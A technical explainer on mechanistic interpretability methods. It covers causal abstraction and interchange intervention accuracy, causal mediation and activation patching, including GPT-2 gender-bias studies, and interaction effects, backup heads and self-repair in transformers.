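Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but allowing any map lets them make nearly any hypothesis succeed. They could weigh accuracy against the complexity of the map, though nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers who use probes faced the same problem with flexible classifiers and never resolved it.

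Most researchers restrict the map. For example, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) uses only linear maps because success with a non-linear map is weaker evidence. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this choice. They trained one network to follow the steps of the formula "($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$)" and another to follow those of "$b$ and ($a$ or $c$)", which always gives the same answer but has different intermediate steps. With linear maps, the formula a network had learned scored a perfect IIA, while the other formula scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, the difference nearly disappeared.

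The restriction is justified only if networks encode the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do so. Some features in language models need several dimensions, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle, but a linear map can still pick out the plane that contains the circle. The lack of counterexamples in large language models is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers have mostly searched with methods that assume linearity.

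A linear map can also perform part of the algorithm's computation, as it does when we align $S$ with $h_2 - h_3$ in network B. DAS allows only rotations, so it would exclude that alignment. A single direction $v$ of length 1 would pass the test only if $v_2(v_1+v_2) = 1$ and $v_2(v_2+v_3) = 0$, and no real $v$ of that length satisfies both equations. Using two directions fails in the same way. Whether network B implements the algorithm therefore depends on whether we allow all linear maps or only rotations.

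### New inputs and untrained baselines

If a map is only a lookup table, it should fail on inputs that were not used to build it. The main Pythia experiment used new sentences for testing, but they could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the non-linear map no longer worked in the untrained 410-million-weight model. In the trained model, it still reached 100%, and a linear map scored fairly high.

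Testing a map on new inputs is less useful for deciding between algorithms. In the experiment with the two logical formulas, the non-linear maps still matched both formulas on freshly sampled inputs. A map can therefore generalise well even if the network does not follow the proposed steps.

Another safeguard is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as high as the trained one, the score comes from the map. On the original Pythia test, this comparison rules out the eight-layer map but not the linear one. But linear maps sometimes gave an IIA above the model's own accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues think this suggests that linear maps may also partly learn the task.

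### One network, several algorithms

Even if we accept linear maps and test only trained networks, several algorithms may still fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025), which Sutter and colleagues cite, found that many algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the alignment map between a given network and a given high-level model is not unique.

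Often this is harmless. An algorithm that adds all three digits in one step is also an abstraction of network A, because it just leaves out $S$. But the algorithms can also conflict. In the version of network B with four hidden units, we can align $x+y$ with $h_2 - h_3$, or $y+z$ with $h_2 - h_1 + h_4$. If we hold the other three units fixed, both alignments pass every interchange test. One algorithm adds $x$ and $y$ first and the other adds $y$ and $z$ first, but the network adds all three digits at once, so passing the tests does not show that the network adds the digits in the algorithm's order.

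Muratore and Mathis identify one reason why IIA is such limited evidence. It depends only on the answer that the high-level algorithm predicts after an intervention, not on the algorithm's internal steps. They built a method that needs no such algorithm. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher lists the answer labels and specifies that swapping the "position of the correct option" should make the model choose the label at the source question's position. The researcher need not describe how the model finds the correct option. The method did about as well on a standard benchmark for locating causal variables as alignment trained on an algorithm's predictions, given the same amount of data and training. A high IIA is therefore good evidence that a part of the network controls an answer in a particular way, but weaker evidence for the algorithm that led the researcher to look there.

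Researchers can narrow the choice of algorithm by testing rival algorithms with the same family of maps and looking for interventions on which their predictions differ. The BERT study did this with intermediate variables that combined slightly different words. This method still compares only the algorithms that researchers thought to try.

### Ranges that hide a wrong algorithm

The result also depends on which values the variables can take. Suppose we test network B only on inputs with $z = 0$, so that $W$ has only one possible value, and align $S$ with $h_2$, which equals $x+y$ on these inputs. With the base (1, 2, 0) and the source (4, 5, 0), copying $h_2$ gives 9, which matches the algorithm's output. The outputs also match for every other pair. The hypothesis fails once $z$ can vary. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), copying $h_2$ gives 15 instead of 12.

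The online post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* draws a stronger conclusion from a similar case, in which two inputs are always equal but only one causes the output. It argues that a high-level model naming the other input as the cause can still count as a valid abstraction, because each high-level intervention has some low-level counterpart with matching results. The model's error appears only when the inputs differ.

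A commenter on the post suggests adding the condition "the two inputs are equal" to the explanation. Networks often learn shortcuts that work only on typical inputs, and a description of such a shortcut can be useful if its limits are clear. The reply is that the condition makes the predictions correct but not the explanation, because the cause in the model is still wrong. This is fair if the aim is to understand the mechanism, but someone who only wants to predict behaviour on typical inputs can accept the condition. Either way, the most direct way to find the error is to separately vary inputs that normally go together.

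### Can a patch wake an idle pathway?

Even alignments that use rotations can mislead. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary of the dispute, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that replacing part of a hidden vector along a chosen direction can create an "interpretability illusion", in which the output changes as predicted only because the intervention has activated a parallel pathway, rather than because the direction controls the feature.

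A small network shows how this could happen. A property $p$ is either 0 or 1, and it reaches the output without passing through the hidden vector we are studying. That vector has two units. The first, $g_1$, equals $p$ but has no effect on the output. The second, $g_2$, is 0 on every input. The output is $p + 2g_2$, which equals $p$ unless an intervention changes $g_2$.

Suppose a base input has $p = 0$ and a source input has $p = 1$, so that their hidden vectors are (0, 0) and (1, 0). We copy only the component along the diagonal direction, which weights $g_1$ and $g_2$ equally. The base vector becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the output rises from 0 to 1, as if the direction carried $p$. The reverse swap also succeeds, so IIA is 100%. Yet $g_1$ has no effect on the output, and $g_2$ never varies without an intervention. Copying the whole hidden vector leaves $g_2$ at 0 and the output unchanged,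 which exposes the problem.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating an intervention, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. In the example, changing the diagonal direction does affect the output, but the network does not use that direction to transmit $p$ on any ordinary input. The objection about illusions is therefore serious for a claim about how the network normally works, but much less so for a claim about how someone could control it. It is also a reason to report the effect of copying the whole vector alongside the effect of copying a part.

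### Does a perfect score certify an abstraction?

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether IIA and more than thirty other measures can distinguish correct explanations from incorrect ones. They assembled ten systems with known high-level descriptions, including a gas, a logic circuit and a computer processor, and made deliberately broken versions of each explanation. They point out that even a perfect IIA does not prove that an abstraction is correct, because IIA compares only outputs, and the intermediate variables may still not match.

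They also built six small pairs of valid and invalid abstractions, each with a fault that is hard to see without the right intervention. IIA separated the valid version from the invalid one in only two of the six. The researchers' own measure, causal abstraction error (CAE), did so in all six. In the notation of the earlier definition, it is

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{i,x}\left[D\big(H_{\omega(i)}(\tau(x)),\ \tau(L_i(x))\big)\right],$$

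where $D$ measures how far apart the two results are, and the average runs over randomly chosen inputs and interventions. The interventions can set several variables at once. They can also disturb the variables in the leftover cell. If disturbing them changes the result, the explanation has left out something that matters. Versions of CAE without this check missed two of the six faults, one of which was a hidden common cause.

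About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the faults. Rarer errors take more interventions to find, in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs on which the explanation is wrong.

This evidence comes mainly from systems other than trained networks. The only neural network among the ten systems was a transformer whose weights were set by a compiler, and only two of the systems had any leftover variables to disturb. Computing CAE also requires specifying which low-level settings correspond to each high-level value, while interchange interventions don't require this. CAE takes the alignment as given. Network B still gets a CAE of zero if we align $S$ with $h_2 - h_3$ and $W$ with $h_3$, because the leftover unit $h_1$ has no effect. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map can pass their test.

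### Statistical guarantees

Researchers usually estimate IIA from a sample of interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides methods for stating how far the estimate may be from the true average. The researcher first has to specify which inputs and interventions the average covers. For example, swapping each high-level variable with 10% probability is a milder test than swapping each with 50% probability, so the two scores support different claims.

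If the researcher fixes the number of independent tests $n$ in advance, a standard bound guarantees that the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating the score to within two percentage points with 95% confidence therefore requires about 4,600 interventions. If each intervention is scored only as right or wrong, exact calculations can give tighter bounds, but some uncertainty always remains. After 1,000 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

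The bound does not hold if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid at all sample sizes simultaneously. A researcher can also focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they reweight the results to match the original mix. Intervals that adapt to the variance of the scores reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30. When Asiaee applied the methods to image classifiers and to GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, some high scores had statistical support, but some apparent differences between interpretability methods did not.

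These guarantees cover sampling error for a fixed alignment, so the test pairs must be separate from those used to train the map. They do not protect against a map that is too flexible. For example, the procedure could correctly certify an IIA close to 100% for an untrained Pythia model with an eight-layer map, tested on new sentences with familiar names.

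## What does causal mediation analysis measure inside a network?

Interchange tests swap activations inside a network and check whether its output matches the prediction of a high-level algorithm. Causal mediation analysis swaps activations in the same way but measures only how much the output changes, so it doesn't need an algorithm for comparison.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Researchers in causal inference developed the definitions mostly for medicine and the social sciences. In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable through which part of the drug's effect reaches the outcome.

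Let $b$ stand for no treatment and $s$ for treatment. $M(b)$ and $M(s)$ are the amounts of aspirin a patient takes without and with treatment. $Y(s, M(b))$ is the health of a patient who gets the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Suppose a patient has a health score of 50, the drug itself adds 5 points, and each aspirin tablet adds 1. The patient takes two tablets with the drug and none without it.

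| Effect | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $Y(s, M(s)) - Y(b, M(b))$ | 57 − 50 = 7 |
| Direct | $Y(s, M(b)) - Y(b, M(b))$ | 55 − 50 = 5 |
| Indirect | $Y(b, M(s)) - Y(b, M(b))$ | 52 − 50 = 2 |

Which effect to measure depends on the question. Pearl points out that a lawsuit over sex discrimination in hiring is about the direct effect of sex, not its effect through qualifications. For male applicants, the direct effect is the change in hiring if employers treated their applications as though they came from women. The indirect effect is the change in hiring if the men had the qualifications they would have had as women.

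In the example with the tablets, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, as they always do in linear models. In other models they may not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose drug works only in combination with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin does nothing on its own, the indirect effect is zero too, yet the treatment works. In general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from treatment to no treatment. For this patient, withdrawing the drug while keeping the aspirin would remove the whole benefit, and subtracting that negative effect from the indirect effect of zero gives the total.

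Pearl calls these effects "natural" because each patient's own behaviour determines how much aspirin they take. For a "controlled" direct effect, the researcher gives everyone the same dose of aspirin and compares the outcomes with and without the drug. There is no controlled indirect effect, because no fixed dose of aspirin stops the drug from acting directly.

Researchers use the name "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. *Network Mendelian randomization*, a paper on mediation in epidemiology, defines it as $Y(s, M(s)) - Y(s, M(b))$, which starts from the treated patient and removes only the extra aspirin. This quantity is also called the total indirect effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and calls Pearl's version the pure indirect effect. Vig and colleagues used Pearl's version.

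### Why the effects are easier to measure in networks

A trial that randomises the drug can measure its total effect, and a trial that also randomises the aspirin can measure controlled direct effects. Researchers could measure the natural effects only if they knew how much aspirin each patient would have taken under the treatment that patient did not receive.

*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) shows that even a crossover trial, which gives each patient both treatments in random order, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. If researchers can block the mediator, a trial that randomises both the treatment and the blocking can separate them, but only if the treatment and the mediator never interact to cause disease.

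Pearl gives a condition under which experiments can still recover the average natural effects. Among patients with the same measured characteristics, the amount of aspirin they take must be unrelated to how they would respond to each combination of drug and aspirin. An unmeasured trait that affects both, such as disease severity, could easily violate this condition.

None of this is necessary in a network, where we can compute all three effects exactly for a pair of inputs from two ordinary runs and two more with the mediator's values swapped.

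We can try this on networks A and B from the first section, which both add three digits. The base input is (1, 2, 3), with output 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), with output 15. The mediator is $h_1 = x+y$, which is 3 on the base input and 9 on the source input.

| Network | Total effect | Indirect effect through $h_1$ | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with output $h_1 + h_3$ | 9 | 12 − 6 = 6 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
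| B, with output $h_2$ | 9 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 15 − 6 = 9 |

The indirect effect is zero in B because nothing passes from $h_1$ to the output.

### Measuring gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues used these definitions to study gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. For the prompt "The nurse said that", they measured the model's next-word preference as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio was about 0.14.

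They then changed "nurse" to "man". The probability of "he" rose to 31.5% and that of "she" fell to 2.4%, giving a ratio of 13.1. Because the ratios vary so much between prompts, they measured every effect as a proportional change. The total effect was therefore

$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6.$$

This figure reflects more than bias. "He" is the expected pronoun after "man", so a model with no preference after "nurse" would still have a total effect of 13.1 − 1 = 12.1 if its ratio for "man" were the same. The stereotype about nurses increases the effect by lowering the starting ratio.

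To find the indirect effect of one neuron (a single activation in a hidden vector), they ran "The nurse said that" again but replaced the neuron's value at the word "nurse" with its value at "man". If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.21, for example, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. To find the direct effect, they ran "The man said that" with the neuron held at its "nurse" value.

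They repeated the neuron experiments on a set of 2,873 prompts, which combined 17 templates with 169 professions. For professions with a male stereotype, such as doctor, they replaced the profession with "woman" and inverted the ratio.

To study attention heads, they used sentences from two existing datasets, Winobias and Winogender. Each sentence contains two people and a pronoun. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured how the ratio between the probabilities of the two continuations changed. The mediator was a head's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to the head's output at the pronoun.

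They started with 160 sentences from the main part of Winobias and 44 from Winogender. For most of the results, they first removed sentences with a negative total effect, then the quarter of the rest with the smallest total effects. In GPT-2 small, this left 87 of the 160 Winobias sentences and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The results for heads therefore describe sentences on which the model already showed the expected bias, and are weaker evidence about how it handles pronouns in general.

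| Model | Weights (millions) | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 82 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 116.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 |

The table gives average total effects. A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights had effects of only 0.07, 0.05 and 0.12, so the effects come from training. On the two pronoun datasets, the effects mostly grew with model size. In the professions data, the effect was larger for words that people rated as more strongly gendered, but the correlation was only moderate, between 0.35 and 0.45 on a logarithmic scale.

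### Ten heads out of 144

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and most had almost no indirect effect on Winobias. Vig and colleagues built up a group of heads by repeatedly adding the one that increased the joint effect the most. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of replacing all 144, and the first six chosen were in layers 4 and 5. The other 134 may still have had effects that offset one another, since some heads increased the effect and many reduced it.

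They also compared the joint effect of all heads with the sum of their separate effects. Across the five models, the difference was between 0.7% and 11.3% of the joint effect, so the heads seemed to work largely independently on these sentences. In every model except the smallest, more of the total effect passed through the heads than around them.

In an example sentence, the three heads with the largest effects attended to different words: one to the person who fits the stereotype, one to the words that follow, and one to the other person. These attention patterns suggest what each head does, but they are evidence separate from the indirect effects.

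The neurons' effects, by contrast, were strongest in the word embeddings, the vectors the model starts from, and in the first layer. About 4% of the neurons could match the joint effect of all of them, but the separate effects added up to far less than the joint effect (4.0 versus 112.3 in GPT-2 small).

Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another's effects. However, they measured effects as proportional changes, which compound, and this may explain part of the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. If each of 100 neurons multiplied the ratio by 1.05, the separate effects would add up to 5, but the joint effect would be $1.05^{100} - 1$, or about 130.

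The researchers repeated the analysis with three other measures of bias and found similar patterns. Transformer-XL and XLNet, two models with other designs, also had a few heads with much larger effects than the rest. The results for BERT and similar models were mixed. These models fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, so there is no single way to score a continuation of several words. In BERT-large, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one scoring method but not under another.

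### Activation patching, causal tracing and path patching

Before 2020, researchers had switched individual neurons on or off to see what each one did. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) credit Vig and colleagues with popularising a systematic version, in which researchers compute an indirect effect for every component. Most researchers now call the procedure activation patching.

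Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study how language models recall facts, uses random noise instead of a second sentence. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, describe its three runs. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The capital of Italy is", and the researchers record its activations and the probability of "Rome". In the corrupted run, they add noise to the vectors for "Italy", which makes the right answer less likely. In the third run, they add the noise again but restore one component $C$ to its clean value. The indirect effect is

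$$\mathrm{IE} = P(\text{Rome} \mid \text{noise}, C \text{ restored}) - P(\text{Rome} \mid \text{noise}).$$

This is Pearl's indirect effect with the noisy prompt as the base input and the clean prompt as the source. Meng and colleagues found strong effects in the middle-layer MLPs at the words that name the subject.

Modica and colleagues applied the method to SpiritLM, a model that accepts both text and speech. With written prompts, the pattern was nearly the same as in the text-only model that SpiritLM was built from. With spoken versions of the prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, though some remained around the subject. The researchers could not tell whether the model recalls facts differently from speech or whether the experimental set-up weakened the signal, for example because speech tokens are hard to match to words.

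Path patching measures a component's effect along a particular route through the network. Suppose a component $m$ adds its value to the output directly and also feeds a second component, $w = 2m$, so that the output is $m + w$. If $m$ is 1 on the base input and 2 on the source input, using the source value everywhere raises the output from 3 to 6. To measure only the route through $w$, we compute $w$ from the source value of $m$ but add the base value of $m$ directly to the output. The output is then 1 + 4 = 5, so the route through $w$ accounts for 2 of the 3 units of increase.

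Pearl defined such path-specific effects in 2001. He noted that holding variables fixed cannot isolate a path, because every variable along it has to change. Instead, the researcher chooses which version of a variable each later component receives. In people, these effects are even harder to estimate than ordinary indirect effects, but measuring each one in a network takes only another run.

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) applies mediation analysis to recent models that process both images and text, from the Qwen3.5, Gemma-4 and InternVL3 families. The model saw two images with the same made-up name, such as "XXX", and had to choose which of two other images was also an XXX. In one example, both named images showed a large object between two small ones. One option repeated this pattern with new objects, and the other reused the original objects but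 broke the pattern.

By patching attention heads, they found one dominant head in each model that favoured the matching pattern and another that favoured the matching objects. Patching such a head shifted the difference between the two answers' scores by about one unit, which changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. Disabling the pattern heads on ARC-AGI-1, a separate set of visual puzzles, reduced performance more than disabling random heads did. But the models did not depend on these heads to reach the pattern-based answer when they reasoned step by step in writing first. A head can therefore account for much less of the effect when a model reasons before answering than when it answers immediately.

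### Choosing a mediator

In Vig and colleagues' results, GPT-2 seems to handle gender in the middle layers when the mediators are attention heads, and in the earliest layers when they are neurons. The two experiments used different sentences, so the comparison is imperfect, but we should expect the location to depend on the mediator. In the profession prompts, only one word changes, so that word's embedding must carry the whole effect. Attention heads matter where the model combines information from several words.

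| Mediator | What a large indirect effect shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Layer, at one position | Relevant information passes through this position at this depth | The vector also contains much else |
| Attention head | The head moves relevant information between positions | One head often has several functions |
| Neuron | This one activation carries part of the effect | Many neurons respond to unrelated things |
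| Direction | This combination of activations carries part of the effect | There are infinitely many to search |

If the mediator is too large, the result is trivial. Copying the residual stream at every position in any layer makes the rest of the run identical to the source run, so the indirect effect equals the total effect. Patching a layer is therefore informative only if the researcher leaves some positions unpatched. The survey's 2024 preprint recommends layers mainly as a starting point for finer tests, or for uses such as model editing, for which knowing roughly where to intervene may be enough.

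Researchers can test heads and neurons one at a time, but testing groups is harder because there are so many. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, which form 73,536 pairs and far more groups of three or more. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) let each component take a mixture of its base and source values, then use gradient descent to find a group with a large joint effect. For GPT-2 medium on Winogender, this was 229 times faster than building a group by adding the best component at each step, and the groups it found had nearly as large an effect.

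Directions can match a property that is spread over many neurons, but researchers first have to find them, usually by training a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a rotation (as in distributed alignment search). The result then depends on that training as well as on the network.

### What an indirect effect leaves open

An indirect effect shows that a component carries part of the effect of a particular input change on a particular output, but not what the component encodes. For example, a third network, C, adds the same three digits by summing the hidden units $2y$ and $x - y + z$. When the input changes from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6), the first unit rises from 4 to 10, so its indirect effect is 6. The indirect effect of $h_1$ in network A is also 6, but $h_1$ encodes $x+y$, while the unit in C encodes only $y$. The direct effects are also the same, even though the two networks follow different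 algorithms.

Changing only $x$, from 1 to 4, would distinguish A from C, because the indirect effect would be 3 in A and 0 in C. The choice of inputs also matters in the gender-bias study, because changing "nurse" to "man" removes the profession as well as altering the gender. A neuron with a large indirect effect might respond to either change. Changing "nurse" to "woman" would help tell the two apart, since it removes the profession but keeps the stereotypical gender.

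Which components have the largest effects also depends on the task. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) measured indirect effects in three models that answer questions about images, using one task that required locating objects and another that required describing how they were arranged. Only two or three of the ten heads with the largest effects on one task were also in the top ten for the other. A ranking of heads for one task is therefore a poor guide to which heads matter for the other, even though the tasks seem closely related.

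A large indirect effect does not show what else a component does. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which used mediation analysis to study gender bias, warns against simply removing the layers with the largest effects. Those layers may also support legitimate tasks, so removing them could make the model worse for people who rely on it for translation or accessibility.

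## When do indirect effects give the wrong ranking of components?

When we patch a component, its indirect effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. If two components amplify each other, or one can replace the other, the same component can look important when we patch in one direction and irrelevant when we patch in the other.

### A worked example of interaction

Suppose a network outputs $(x+y)\cdot z$, and the mediator is $m = x+y$. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 6, 9), so $m$ rises from 3 to 10 and $z$ from 3 to 9. Four runs cover every combination:

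| | $z = 3$ | $z = 9$ |
|---|---|---|
| $m = 3$ | 9 | 27 |
| $m = 10$ | 30 | 90 |

The total effect is 90 − 9 = 81. Moving only the mediator to its source value raises the output to 30, so the pure indirect effect is 21. Moving only $z$ raises it to 27, so the pure direct effect is 18. Together these account for 39 of the 81. The other 42 is the interaction, which appears only when $m$ and $z$ change together:

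$$\mathrm{INT} = 90 - 30 - 27 + 9 = 42.$$

We can also start from the source run and set only the mediator back to 3. The output falls from 90 to 27, so the total indirect effect is 63, which equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction.

The run with $m = 3$ and $z = 9$ can give either a total or a pure indirect effect. If the baseline is (1, 2, 3), it gives a total indirect effect of 63. If the baseline is (4, 6, 9), only the mediator differs from its baseline value, so the run gives a pure indirect effect of −63 for the reverse change. A reported effect is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher says which input is the baseline.

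The terminology is also inconsistent. "Natural indirect effect" can mean either the pure or the total indirect effect, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues use it for the total one. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) calls the result of patching a component its "total effect", because it treats the component as the cause rather than the input.

### Two directions of patching

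In most patching experiments, researchers start with a clean prompt that the model answers correctly and change part of it to make a corrupted prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use "denoising" for copying a clean activation into the corrupted run and "noising" for copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. Denoising tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour needs that component. If the corrupted prompt is the baseline, denoising measures the pure indirect effect and noising measures the total indirect effect.

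They illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a logic gate. Both are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. If the gate computes "A and B", restoring A alone (denoising) doesn't recover the behaviour, but corrupting A alone (noising) breaks it. A's pure indirect effect is therefore 0, its total indirect effect is 1, and the interaction is +1. If the gate computes "A or B", restoring A alone recovers the behaviour and corrupting A alone doesn't break it, so the pure indirect effect is 1, the total indirect effect is 0, and the interaction is −1. The same holds for B, so denoising one component at a time misses both components of an "and", and noising one at a time misses both components of an "or".

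### Why every component in a transformer has a bypass

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the effect measured by noising any component of a transformer includes an interaction term. The residual stream continues past each attention head, and the other heads in the layer add their results to it. When we patch one head, the rest of the stream still comes from the original input. Later layers process the sum, and their response to the patched head can depend on the rest of the stream.

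Avin, Shpitser and Pearl described the underlying problem in 2005 and called it the recanting witness. It arises when a variable lies both on the path we want to measure and on a route around the mediator. To isolate the path, the variable would have to take its source value when it feeds the mediator and its base value when it feeds the other route. In a transformer, the residual stream entering a layer is such a variable. Denoising gives the pure effect because it produces this combination of values.

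The size of the interaction depends on how far the change of input moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how sharply the later layers curve in between. Let $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ be the changes in the component's output and in the bypass, and let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the residual stream into the measured output. Then

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|,$$

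where $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature, and $\bar{H}$ is its average over the region between the four runs. In the worked example, $m$ moves by 7, $z$ moves by 6 and the relevant second derivative of $m \cdot z$ is 1, so the interaction is 7 × 6 × 1 = 42. The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass doesn't change, or if their effects on the output simply add.

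### How far the two rankings diverge

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by each effect and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means that the rankings are identical.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
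| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object identification, unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object identification, unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 32. The corrupted prompt replaces 32 with 01. The rankings match most closely when the two prompts are most alike. In subject-verb agreement, for example, the prompts differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural.

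These correlations cover every head, including many that hardly affect the task, and the order of those heads may be mostly noise. A low correlation therefore doesn't by itself mean that the rankings differ on the most important heads, though for indirect object identification they do.

The bound may also explain why Vig and colleagues found little interaction between attention heads and the rest of the model in their gender-bias study. On the Winobias sentences, they only replaced "she" with "he", which probably changed the activations very little. But a small edit to the text doesn't guarantee little interaction, since the correlation of 0.603 comes from gender-bias prompts taken from the same study.

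Artificial test cases can hide the problem altogether. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, which researchers use to check interpretability methods against a known answer. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found no interaction for any component or input pair in 99 of 129 compiled programs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so patching one variable rarely changes how the network responds to another. A patching method that works well on such programs may still fail on a trained model.

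### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known ranking failure comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The team identified a circuit of 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy "Mary" to the output. Removing all three reduced the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" by only 5%, because other heads now supplied the name. The team picked the eight of these heads with the largest direct effects after the removal and called them backup name movers.

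Noising can make the main component of such a system look unimportant. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that one name mover had the largest pure indirect effect of all 144 heads (2.58) but ranked only twelfth by total indirect effect (0.29). Another ranked second by pure indirect effect but 142nd by total indirect effect, because corrupting it alone slightly improved the answer.

Ranking by the pure effect misses most of the nine earlier heads that help to detect that "John" occurs twice. All nine are in the top 26 by total effect, but only one is in the top 26 by pure effect. The corrupted prompt contains three different names, so restoring one of these heads has almost no effect while the rest of the chain is still processing a prompt with no repeated name.

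*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that later layers compensate for a missing attention layer even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, but this finding means dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for single heads on general text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, though it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Possibly 30% of it occurs without a backup component, because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before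 the output. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division amplifies whatever remains.

Researchers also disagree about whether backups are inactive until another component fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component if we measure each component separately in the intact model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are already active. They studied true/false judgments in four language models. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, they reduced it in steps and then reversed it. If backups switched on, their contributions should have stayed flat and then jumped, but the contributions of 68 of 81 later components changed roughly linearly.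 In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could test on indirect object identification behaved the same way.

We would expect a straight line from the kind of interaction in the worked example, where changing $z$ from 3 to 9 adds $6m$ to the output. The contribution of $z$ depends on $m$ at every value of $m$, without any switch. Gong and colleagues' own figures also fit this account better than the view that the backups are completely dormant. The eight backups together contributed 0.57 to the score gap before the name movers were removed and 1.68 afterwards, and their contribution grew as more name movers were removed. But Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to only three signal strengths, and most of their evidence comes from a single task.

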